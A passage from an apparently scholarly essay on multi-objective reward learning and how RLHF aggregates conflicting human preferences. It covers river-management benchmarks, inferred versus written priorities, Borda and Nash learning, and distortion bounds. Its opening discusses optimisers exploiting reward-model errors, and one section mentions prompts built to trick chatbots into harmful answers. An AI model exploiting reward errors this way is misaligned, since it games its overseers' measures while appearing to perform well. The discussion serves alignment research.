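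Adding reward models also gives an optimiser more errors to exploit. If each model badly misjudges 5% of possible policies, independently of the others, at least one misjudges 19% of policies when there are four models, and 40% when there are ten. Averaging many models reduces the typical error, but a strong optimiser selects for unusually large ones. Errors can also be correlated. If two reward models both favour long answers, a padded answer can score well on both, so their agreement is not evidence that the answer is good. In Pareto-Lenient Consensus, an inflated score on one objective can also switch off a justified penalty from another. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their consensus is only as reliable as the reward models behind it.

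A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far training can exploit such errors. It also helps to score the results with an evaluator that was not used in training, and to have people read the highest-scoring answers for each objective.

### General and specialised methods on two rivers

Finding good trade-offs can be difficult even when the rewards are correct. *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) tested three general multi-objective learning methods on simulations of two river systems. It compared these methods with EMODPS, which water researchers developed for reservoirs. EMODPS evolves a population of policies and keeps those with the best trade-offs.

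The Nile simulation has four dams, with monthly decisions over 20 years. Its four objectives are Egypt's irrigation, Sudan's irrigation, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam and Ethiopia's hydropower, so they represent countries that have argued over the river for years. The Susquehanna simulation, set in the eastern United States, covers one year, with decisions every four hours. Its six objectives include recreation, the water supply of two cities and cooling water for a nuclear plant. Each method trained for 48 hours, with five repetitions.

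The researchers used two main measures of quality. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region of scores, measured from a poor reference point, that at least one policy in the set matches or beats on every objective. *Expected utility* is the average result for users who each pick the best policy for their own weighted sum of the objectives. The table gives hypervolume as a percentage of EMODPS's.

| Method | Nile: hypervolume | Nile: expected utility | Nile: policies | Susquehanna: hypervolume | Susquehanna: expected utility | Susquehanna: policies |
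|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 61.6 | 845 | 100% | 1,012 | 969 |
| GPI-LS | 90% | 58.7 | 28 | 18% | 610 | 90 |
| PCN | 28% | 28.4 | 52 | 0.2% | 624 | 58 |
| CAPQL | 20% | 28.5 | 31 | 3% | 989 | 68 |

On the Nile, GPI-LS nearly matched the specialised method, even though it searches only for policies that are best under some weighted sum and so would miss a policy like B. It also returned 28 policies instead of 845, which Osika and colleagues consider an advantage for people who have to choose among them.

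On the Susquehanna, all three general methods fell far behind in hypervolume. The percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because hypervolume multiplies the shortfalls on all the objectives. A policy that reached 75% of another's score on each of six objectives would have 18% of its hypervolume. By expected utility, CAPQL came within about 2% of EMODPS, despite having 3% of its hypervolume. Osika and colleagues found that CAPQL did well on every objective except recreation. It could therefore serve users almost as well as EMODPS on average, by this measure, while offering little to people who care mainly about recreation.

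## Whether to infer the trade-off, leave it open or write it down

Somebody has to decide how important recreation on the Susquehanna is before we can judge how much CAPQL's neglect of it matters. A designer can infer the weights from past decisions, as IRL does, or compute the Pareto front and let people choose a policy from it. Alternatively, an authority, such as a government or the company that owns the system, can write the priorities down.

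### What each route requires

| | Infer from behaviour | Leave the choice open | Write priorities down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Records of decisions, a list of features, and a model of how people make mistakes | A reward function for every objective, and a way to predict each policy's results | A text precise enough to apply to real cases |
| Computing cost | Often one optimisation for every adjustment of the weights | One optimisation for every policy on the front | One optimisation, plus tests of whether the system follows the text |
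| Burden on people | Little beyond their normal work | Comparing tens or hundreds of policies | Negotiating the text and revising it |
| Number of objectives | As many as the records can tell apart | Usually two to four | No fixed limit, but more objectives mean more possible conflicts |
| Who ends up deciding | The people in the records, and whoever chose the features | Whoever picks the policy, and whoever chose the objectives | The authority, and whoever interprets its text |

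Kitaoka and Eto's algorithm has to find the best policy again each time it adjusts the weights, so inferring the weights can take many times as much computation as optimising for known ones. Likmeta and colleagues avoid this by working from logs alone.

Leaving the choice open means preparing for trade-offs that perhaps nobody wants. A team that tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would need 11 training runs for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Good algorithms skip most of these, but the number of runs still grows quickly as objectives are added. Vamplew and colleagues mention one project that balances 19 objectives for a language model, including honesty, verbosity and safety. It adjusts the trade-off to the context instead of asking people to choose from a Pareto front.

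A larger front also gives the people choosing more to read. EMODPS's 845 policies for the Nile have 3,380 scores in total, while GPI-LS's 28 policies have 112, which a committee could plausibly read in one meeting.

### What past behaviour can justify

The main argument for inference is that people's decisions reveal trade-offs they can't state. The operator at Lake Como and the radiotherapy planners never had to write down their weights, but their decisions contained information about those weights. Decisions with real consequences are also harder to fake than survey answers. For example, a water authority may announce that flood safety comes first when the way it has released water over the past ten years suggests otherwise.

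However, people's behaviour also reflects the pressure they are under. Suppose a moderator weighs free expression at 0.7 and harm prevention at 0.3, so that policy A leads C by 4 points. The network's managers punish moderators for every threat they miss, but not for removing harmless posts. If the moderator dislikes this punishment as much as losing 6 points, C leads by 2. An IRL method that leaves out the punishment solves 20w − 10 = −2 and infers a weight of 0.4 on free expression, which reflects both the moderator's values and the managers' power over the moderator. The designer can separate the two by adding the punishment as a feature, provided the logs include periods when the managers applied it differently.

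In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) describe a similar problem across whole societies. They cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Kazeev and Phan regard tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. A recruitment system that inferred its objectives from hiring records would learn to favour people with connections and help preserve the practice. The survey figure shows how common people think *wasta* is, not whether they approve of it, so it is weak evidence about their values but a good illustration of how far behaviour and values may differ.

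*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, so a system can satisfy their expressed preferences by changing what they want. If moderators see the system's recommendation before they decide, their logged decisions will partly reflect its influence. A team that wants to infer the moderators' own weights should therefore have them decide some cases without seeing a recommendation.

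Even a perfect estimate would only describe what the moderators do. It wouldn't show that the network ought to do the same, or that moderators should have more say than the users who left because of abuse and so don't appear in the logs. Inference is more convincing when the people in the records are the ones entitled to decide, and when they still endorse the inferred weights after seeing the resulting policy.

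### Choosing from the front

A Pareto front keeps the dispute visible. Anyone who prefers A has to look at its score of 0 on harm prevention, and moderators who lose the argument can see exactly what the decision sacrificed. It is also easy to switch policies if priorities change, because the others are ready to use.

Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues (2023) that chooses from a set of finished policies by inferring what its human user prefers. It starts with one policy and watches how the user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of that person's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better. This works for a single user, but on a social network almost any decision displeases somebody, so the designer would still have to choose whose displeasure counts.

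Groups can choose from a front by discussion or by voting, but Vamplew and colleagues warn that this takes time and that every voting system has limitations. A group faced with 845 policies will also need somebody to shorten the list, and that person may have more influence than the people who vote on the last five. The group could limit this influence by agreeing on minimum scores first, so that everyone can see why a policy was excluded.

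A more serious objection is that the choice of objectives limits the options before anyone sees them. Policy D, which includes a right of appeal, is not on the front because no column measures appeals, so the people choosing never learn that a right of appeal was available. The number of columns can also change which policy wins, even if nobody's views change. Suppose the designer splits harm prevention into "threats" and "insults", and C scores 10 on both while A scores 0. With equal weights, A and C tie at 5 on the original two columns, but C wins by 6.7 to 3.3 on the new three.

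Defenders of leaving the trade-off open can reply that inferring it or writing it down also depends on somebody's list of objectives, and that objectives shown as column headings in a table are at least easy to dispute. That reply is fair, but it supports leaving the choice open only if people can add objectives as well as choose among the options in the table.

### Are preferences the right target?

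All of this assumes that the aim is to satisfy people's preferences once they are known. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that assumption, which they call *preferentist*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a number for how much somebody prefers C to A discards those reasons. It also hides the possibility that some values have no common scale. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy.

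They also object that, when combining preferences, researchers confuse overall preferences with judgements about a particular norm. A moderator may want a post removed because its author is unbearable, yet judge that the network's rules allow it. From a question such as "Which result is better?", the moderator can't tell whether to give the preference or the judgement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role, as a good assistant or moderator would. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, which could differ from one system to another. They still see a place for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. They describe their paper as a critical review with relatively brief arguments, and don't claim to have settled the matter.

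Pluralists, who want AI systems to serve people with different values, can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list multi-objective representations among the alternatives to a single utility function, so their criticism applies more to a single learned reward than to a reward vector. Pluralists can also doubt that negotiation avoids the problem of choosing weights. Moderators who disagree about how much free expression counts will probably also disagree about what a good moderator does, and the network still needs a moderation policy if the negotiation fails.

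Even so, people can sometimes agree on a norm without agreeing on weights. Supporters of A and supporters of C might both accept that moderators must give a reason for every removal, A's supporters because it restrains the moderators and C's because it teaches users the rules. Estimating either group's weights would not reveal this agreement unless giving reasons were one of the objectives. It therefore makes sense to look for shared norms first and compute trade-offs for what remains.

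Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as a target, but they distrust negotiation too, because people with unacceptable values could write those values into the result. As evidence that such values are widespread, they cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary for raising a child. They propose that an AI system should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, subject to three constraints that no group's preferences can override: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If no answer satisfies all three, the system should refuse.

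Making honesty a constraint prevents lies that a weighted sum would permit when their benefits outweigh the loss of honesty. Suppose exaggerating a drug's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, which gains 5 points for health and loses 2 for honesty. With equal weights, the system would exaggerate. If honesty is a constraint, the system can still choose what to emphasise but can't exaggerate, however large the gain.

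Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan are pluralists who accept different answers where no external benchmark proves one side right and both sides can respect the constraints. One of their examples is the conflict between economic growth and conservation. Policies A, B and C would all seem to qualify, provided the network applies its rules predictably and tells users the truth about removals. The floor could therefore rule out some bad ways of running each policy, but the moderators would still have to choose between the three policies.

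A pluralist can also question how neutral the floor is. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged against something other than public opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. They concede that choosing to rely on external benchmarks belongs to a particular tradition. Their reply works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, since a government can apply an unjust law predictably. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

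The floor doesn't entirely avoid preferences either. Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people want from AI when they reflect, which is still a preference, though a more considered one. They also accept that a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, because users would abandon an assistant that refused both. People who share the floor could draw that line in different places. The dispute with pluralists is partly about emphasis, since Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralist proposals already include safety limits but object that they treat those limits as secondary.

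### Priorities written by developers

The companies that build the leading chatbots already publish their priorities, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't leave everything to the model's judgement because greater intelligence doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs a system should make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would also have no way to debate which content a model should refuse to provide.

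The Spec contains two main kinds of instruction. *Hard rules* are limits that neither developers nor users can override, such as the refusal to help someone make a bomb. In multi-objective optimisation, these would be constraints. *Defaults* apply until somebody asks for something else. The model may infer from the conversation that a user wants a different tone, but it needs an explicit instruction to depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI thus writes down the limits, leaves many trade-offs to users, and specifies where the model may infer what they want.

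Some written rules settle a conflict directly. For example, honesty and warmth can conflict when a user shares a bad poem. OpenAI wants the model to follow norms of politeness but not to tell white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests. This rule doesn't assign weights to honesty and warmth, but it is specific enough for people who disagree with it to object to.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation of its approach, but that doesn't settle how to trade off the other four against each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the values often conflict and that the ranking of instructions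 underneath them has hardly changed. That ranking, the *chain of command*, puts OpenAI's instructions above those of developers, and developers' above those of users. It settles many conflicts according to who gave an instruction rather than which value matters more.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document about trade-offs. A moderation guide with only death threats and birthday wishes as examples would be equally compatible with A, B and C.

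In one new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI has in effect accepted the objection to relying on inferred preferences, at least when the person can be asked.

Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027, and that it aims to ensure humans keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the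 company's future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft also bans certain actions. Like one of OpenAI's hard rules, a ban sets a limit but doesn't help with a choice between two answers that both respect it.

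These documents also differ in their intended readers. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, so that they can understand and criticise it. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic writes it primarily for the model and puts precision above accessibility. Outsiders can read both documents, but the Spec is probably easier for them to dispute because it is written for them.

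In each case the company decides. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI reports that employees could often reach real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. This is encouraging for the method, but these people share an employer and perhaps many opinions, so it doesn't show that the public would agree. OpenAI does ask people where they disagree with the new balance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Microsoft is seeking feedback on its draft too, but the companies choose which feedback to accept.

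A written priority also has no effect until training teaches the model to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, contradict it, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't hold in new situations. A user who wants to know how a model balances honesty against warmth therefore has to look at its answers as well as the document.

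### Matching the route to the dispute

A team can use different routes for different parts of a problem. Suppose the law requires a score of at least 3 on harm prevention. That minimum belongs in a written rule, and it excludes policy A. If the network doesn't use lotteries, that leaves B and C. Moderators with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefer B, by 4 points to 3, and those with the opposite weights prefer C, by 7 to 4. The team could use the moderators' logs to estimate how many belong to each group, show everyone the two remaining policies, and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

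| Route | Conditions that favour it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from behaviour | The task is narrow. The people in the records are skilled, want similar things and endorse the inferred weights when they see them. | The system copies habits, working conditions or other people's power, and the designer mistakes them for values. |
| Leave the choice open | There are few objectives and the results of each policy are predictable. A recognised group has the time and the right to choose. | The front is too large to read, so whoever shortens it decides, or a missing objective removes a good policy before anyone sees it. |
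| Write priorities down | Some limits must hold for everyone, or no useful records exist. People can hold the authority to account. | Agreeable words conceal the hard conflicts, the authority ignores those it affects, or the trained system doesn't follow the text. |

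## What happens when conflicting feedback is pooled

When a team trains one reward model on many people's comparisons, it decides whose trade-off counts, perhaps without discussing it. Training combines conflicting answers in the same way as a particular voting rule, so the result depends on that rule as well as on what people want.

Suppose 60% of the moderators put a weight of 0.8 on free expression and 0.2 on harm prevention, and the other 40% reverse these weights. The table shows each group's *utility* for each policy, which is the weighted sum of the policy's scores on the two objectives.

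| Policy | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, permissive | 8 | 2 |
| B, mixed | 4 | 4 |
| C, strict | 2 | 8 |

The majority ranks the policies A, B, C, and the minority ranks them C, B, A. If everyone answers comparisons according to these rankings, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C.

### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

An answer's *Borda score* is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. A's score is 0.6, because 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B's is (0.4 + 0.6)/2, or 0.5, and C's is 0.4.

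With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves this for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. For the proof, let r(y) be the learned score of answer y, σ the logistic function and P(y, z) the share of people who prefer y to z. Suppose that every pair comes up equally often and that the best-fitting scores are finite.

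1. Training adjusts r(y) until the loss stops falling. The slope of the loss is proportional to [the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over every other answer z] − [the sum of P(y, z) over the same answers]. At the best scores this is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. Now add ½ to both sums, as if y also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the sum of predictions now covers all the answers. It equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every answer z.
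3. The function f is the same for every answer, and it always rises with t. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r, and the reverse.

In the moderation example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. The model predicts that 57% prefer A to B and 63% prefer A to C. The true share is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong but their average is right. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears, so whoever selects the pairs also influences the ranking.

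Training a policy on these scores exaggerates the result. If training penalises moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(k × score), where a weaker penalty means a larger k. If A, B and C start out equally likely and k is 10, the system chooses A 93% of the time, B 6% and C less than 1%. Without the penalty, it always chooses A.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's answer. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order stays the same. But suppose B adds a right of appeal and the minority now ranks the policies B, C, A. Everyone then prefers B to C, and the Borda scores become 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. Pooling the individual labels now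 puts B first. Taking majority labels still puts A first, because A wins both its contests by 60 to 40.

Both results are computed correctly. The Borda rule rewards answers that many people find acceptable, which its defenders see as a virtue in a compromise. Critics object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A team that cleans its data by majority vote stops following the Borda rule, perhaps without knowing that the choice is disputed.

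### Different winners from the same people

With the original rankings, the Borda order is A, B, C. The average utilities are 5.6 for A, 4.4 for C and 4 for B, which puts B last. If the law ruled out A, a team using the Borda rule would choose B, while a team maximising average utility would choose C.

A team could instead maximise the utility of whichever group is worse off. The worse-off group gets 2 points under A, 4 under B and 2 under C, so the team would choose B. If the team allows lotteries, an even coin toss between A and C is better still, because it gives both groups an average of 5.

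The averages in the table assume that a point is worth the same to every moderator, since everyone's weights sum to 1. This assumption can't be tested with the comparisons. If the minority cared twice as much about everything, its utilities would be 4, 8 and 16, and C would have the highest average, 7.6 against 6.4 for A. Every moderator's ranking and every answer in the data would stay the same.

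### How much welfare comparisons can lose

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a hypothetical example of the harm this can do. A company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

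Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by *distortion*, the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

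(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

Their proof uses a population whose comparisons don't show which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from any ordinary answer and 0 from the special one. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 37.8%, so it wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or 50%, of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of each ordinary answer.

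The bound gets worse as people become more reliable because, as with demonstrations, their mistakes give information about how much better one option is than another. Noisy people choose the better option more often when the difference is large, while perfectly reliable people choose it every time, however small the difference.

Ordinary RLHF does worse than the bound. When nothing ties the policy to a starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the formula above (6.4 when β is 5). They also show that for large β it can be about β, twice the unavoidable amount. When the policy must stay close to a starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen if most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The choice is then between two other answers, whose scores mostly reflect how each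 fared against the popular one. A tiny group of enthusiasts can put one ahead even though most people prefer the other.

All these figures describe worst cases, and a typical dataset may lose much less. Asking each person for more information can also reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to work out how different types of people are distributed in the population. A team can then optimise average utility, the worse-off group's utility or some other goal. Asking each moderator two linked questions takes very little extra work, but the team has to store each moderator's answers together.

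### Copies, shared parameters and cycles

*Near-duplicates.* A language model often writes the same answer in several ways, and each version counts as another opponent. In the earlier case where B offers an appeal, B leads A by 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose the data now contain four paraphrases of A, and people choose between them at random. B is then compared with A four times and with C once, so its Borda score falls to (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5, or 0.52. Each version of A scores (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5, or 0.54, so A wins even though nobody's opinion of the policies has changed.

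Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025). It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so four paraphrases of A would together get roughly the weight of one. Adding another near-copy then barely changes the scores. However, somebody has to choose how to measure the closeness of two answers. Software may rate two moderation notices as nearly identical when they differ only by the word "not".

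The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. This can break *unanimity*, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen with Bradley–Terry training and many similar methods when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues explain the proof.

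A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model has two features, free expression and clarity. Everyone wants clarity, but they care more about expression, of which 60% want more and 40% want less. One pair of answers differs by 1 point on each feature, with the same answer ahead on both. In another pair, one answer has 0.1 more expression and 0.1 less clarity. Each time, 60% choose the answer with more expression, so the model needs a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a and b are the weights on expression and clarity, then

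a + b = 0.41 and 0.1 × (a − b) = 0.41,

which gives an a of about 2.2 and a b of about −1.8. The model penalises clarity, which everybody wants. Evidence to the contrary may not correct it. If a third pair differs only by 0.01 in clarity, everyone chooses the clearer answer, and all three pairs come up equally often, b is still about −1.3.

No single reward function can fit majority preferences that form a cycle, as in the example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues, where majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why in a case where each majority is two-thirds. Fitting each majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores add up to zero around a cycle. The best fit therefore gives all three answers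 the same score, so the reward model represents the two-thirds majorities as indifference.

Dong and colleagues show that making a reward model more detailed has two opposite effects. The model can separate answers that a cruder one treats as identical, which improves the fit, but it then has to rank more answers, and there are more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

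The moderators' majority preferences can't form a cycle if they all accept the same two columns of scores and differ only in their weights. As the weight on free expression rises, one policy's lead over another changes linearly, so it changes sign at most once. If the moderator with the middle weight prefers A to B, everyone on one side of that moderator does too, and together they form a majority. The majority's ranking is therefore the middle moderator's ranking, which has no cycle. If a team finds a cycle in its moderators' answers, the moderators probably disagree about something other than the weight, such as a third objective or the meaning of harm.

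### Voting strategically

*Distributional Preference Learning* points out that the Borda rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the original example, the minority ranks the policies C, B, A and ends up with A. If its members pretend to prefer B to C, B's Borda score rises to 0.7 and B wins, which doubles their utility from 2 to 4. The majority can retaliate by pretending to prefer C to B. A then wins again with 0.6, but C scores 0.5 and B 0.4, so the reward model learns the wrong order for B and C. Users who know that their ratings train the system have more reason to misreport than paid contractors, who may have little.

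Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules that are *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system makes many separate choices between two options. One such rule holds a vote on each choice and counts only which side people take, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Another is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants, so lying can only hurt the liar.

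Both rules also satisfy unanimity, but protection against lying has drawbacks. If people vote on each choice, the same 60% can win every time. Votes also don't record how strongly people feel, so the rule can't help a minority that cares far more than the majority about some choice, which was the problem in the Pell Grant example.

### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns an average and a variance for each answer, and another learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Training fits the distributions that make the recorded choices most probable, assuming that each comparison draws one score from each answer's distribution and the higher score wins.

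For the moderators, one solution fits the comparisons exactly. A scores high with probability 0.6 and low otherwise, B always scores in the middle, and C scores high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. The designer can see from the wide spreads for A and C that people disagree about them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model was not told which criterion applied to which pair. With the average-and-variance version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the combined data, so the method did detect that relevant information was missing.

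They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each with a safe answer and a harmful one, and counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer. The cautious models in the table judge an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its average.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
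| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning distributions did not help by itself. Both versions did worse than the standard model on the harmful prompts until the researchers added caution. The improvement therefore comes from the value judgement that a safer answer should beat one with a serious chance of being bad by someone's standard. In the moderation example, caution selects B. This suits dangerous requests, but it gives anyone with a strong objection something close to a veto. The method also cannot distinguish low scores that reflect different values from those that reflect misunderstandings.

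### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) follows the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for whoever is worst off. The method first sorts people into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their comparisons, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains a single policy using the worst-score rule, with groups in place of objectives. At every step it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy in that group's favour, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

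The researchers simulated annotators by giving GPT-4 different preferences. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the figures were 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

They then measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the starting model by each group's standards. In one test, a policy trained on a single reward model with the 10-to-1 data won 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%. But the researchers describe an even split of users for their clustering step, so a fairer comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups, which won 56% and 52%. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The clustering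 put every simulated person in the right group, but real people rarely fall into two such distinct groups.

A more basic objection is that the two groups' reward scores may not be comparable. Adding 5 to every score of a Bradley–Terry model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If the minority's learned scores were 7, 9 and 13 instead of 2, 4 and 8, the lowest group score would be 7 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The method would then choose A, which the minority likes least. A team can avoid this by measuring each group's gain over a common starting point, such as the original model, though it still has to assume that one point means the same to both groups.

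Critics can also object that a group of 1% counts as much as a group of 60%, so a small group with extreme demands could control the policy. The team determines who gets this protection when it chooses the number of groups.

### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, instead of scoring each answer. It then sets up a game in which two policies each propose an answer and the preferred answer wins. It seeks a policy that wins at least half the time against any rival. Such a policy always exists if it can choose at random. In the two-thirds cycle described by Dong and colleagues, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time, which preserves the disagreement.

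In practice, the policy improves by competing with versions of itself. In the original algorithm, Nash-MD, each opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The researchers tested it on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simpler self-play may be unstable and proposes a more stable version.

The main argument for Nash learning is that, as Gölz and colleagues show, no method can guarantee lower distortion. This result holds whichever pairs people compare and however close the policy must stay to the starting model. Exact copies of an answer don't affect it either, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

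But Nash learning equates fairness with majority rule. Because 60% prefer A to both of the others, the policy always chooses A and the minority gets 2 points. It would do the same with a majority of 50.1%. The welfare guarantee covers the average over everybody, but Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that it does not extend to subgroups. Their method gives people different answers according to their groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, this reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method is harder to apply when a network removes a post, because the post is usually removed for everybody.

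### Giving each view its share

If 50.1% of people prefer A and 49.9% prefer C, both RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning always choose A, and a tiny shift in opinion would make them always choose C. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, regard this as unrepresentative and fragile. They propose that the policy should choose each answer with a probability at least roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, and that a group's size should limit how much it can gain for its favourite by lying.

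Random dictatorship satisfies both perfectly, and would choose A 60% of the time and C 40%. However, nobody can compute it from pooled comparisons, because these don't determine how many people rank each policy first. If half the moderators rank the policies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly and half the moderators rank A first. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then nobody ranks A first.

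The comparisons still limit how many people can have each answer as their first choice. Only 40% prefer B to A, so at most 40% can have B as their first choice. Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to work out which shares are possible, then build a policy that reflects them. The designer can also adjust a setting to move gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing an answer that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one. A team that records who gave each label can often skip this estimation by asking people for their first choice.

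Proportionality looks fair when people use a system many times and no view is intolerable. It is less attractive when 2% of people want death threats to stay up, since they would get their way in 2% of cases. It also ignores everything except first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks a close second would never win.

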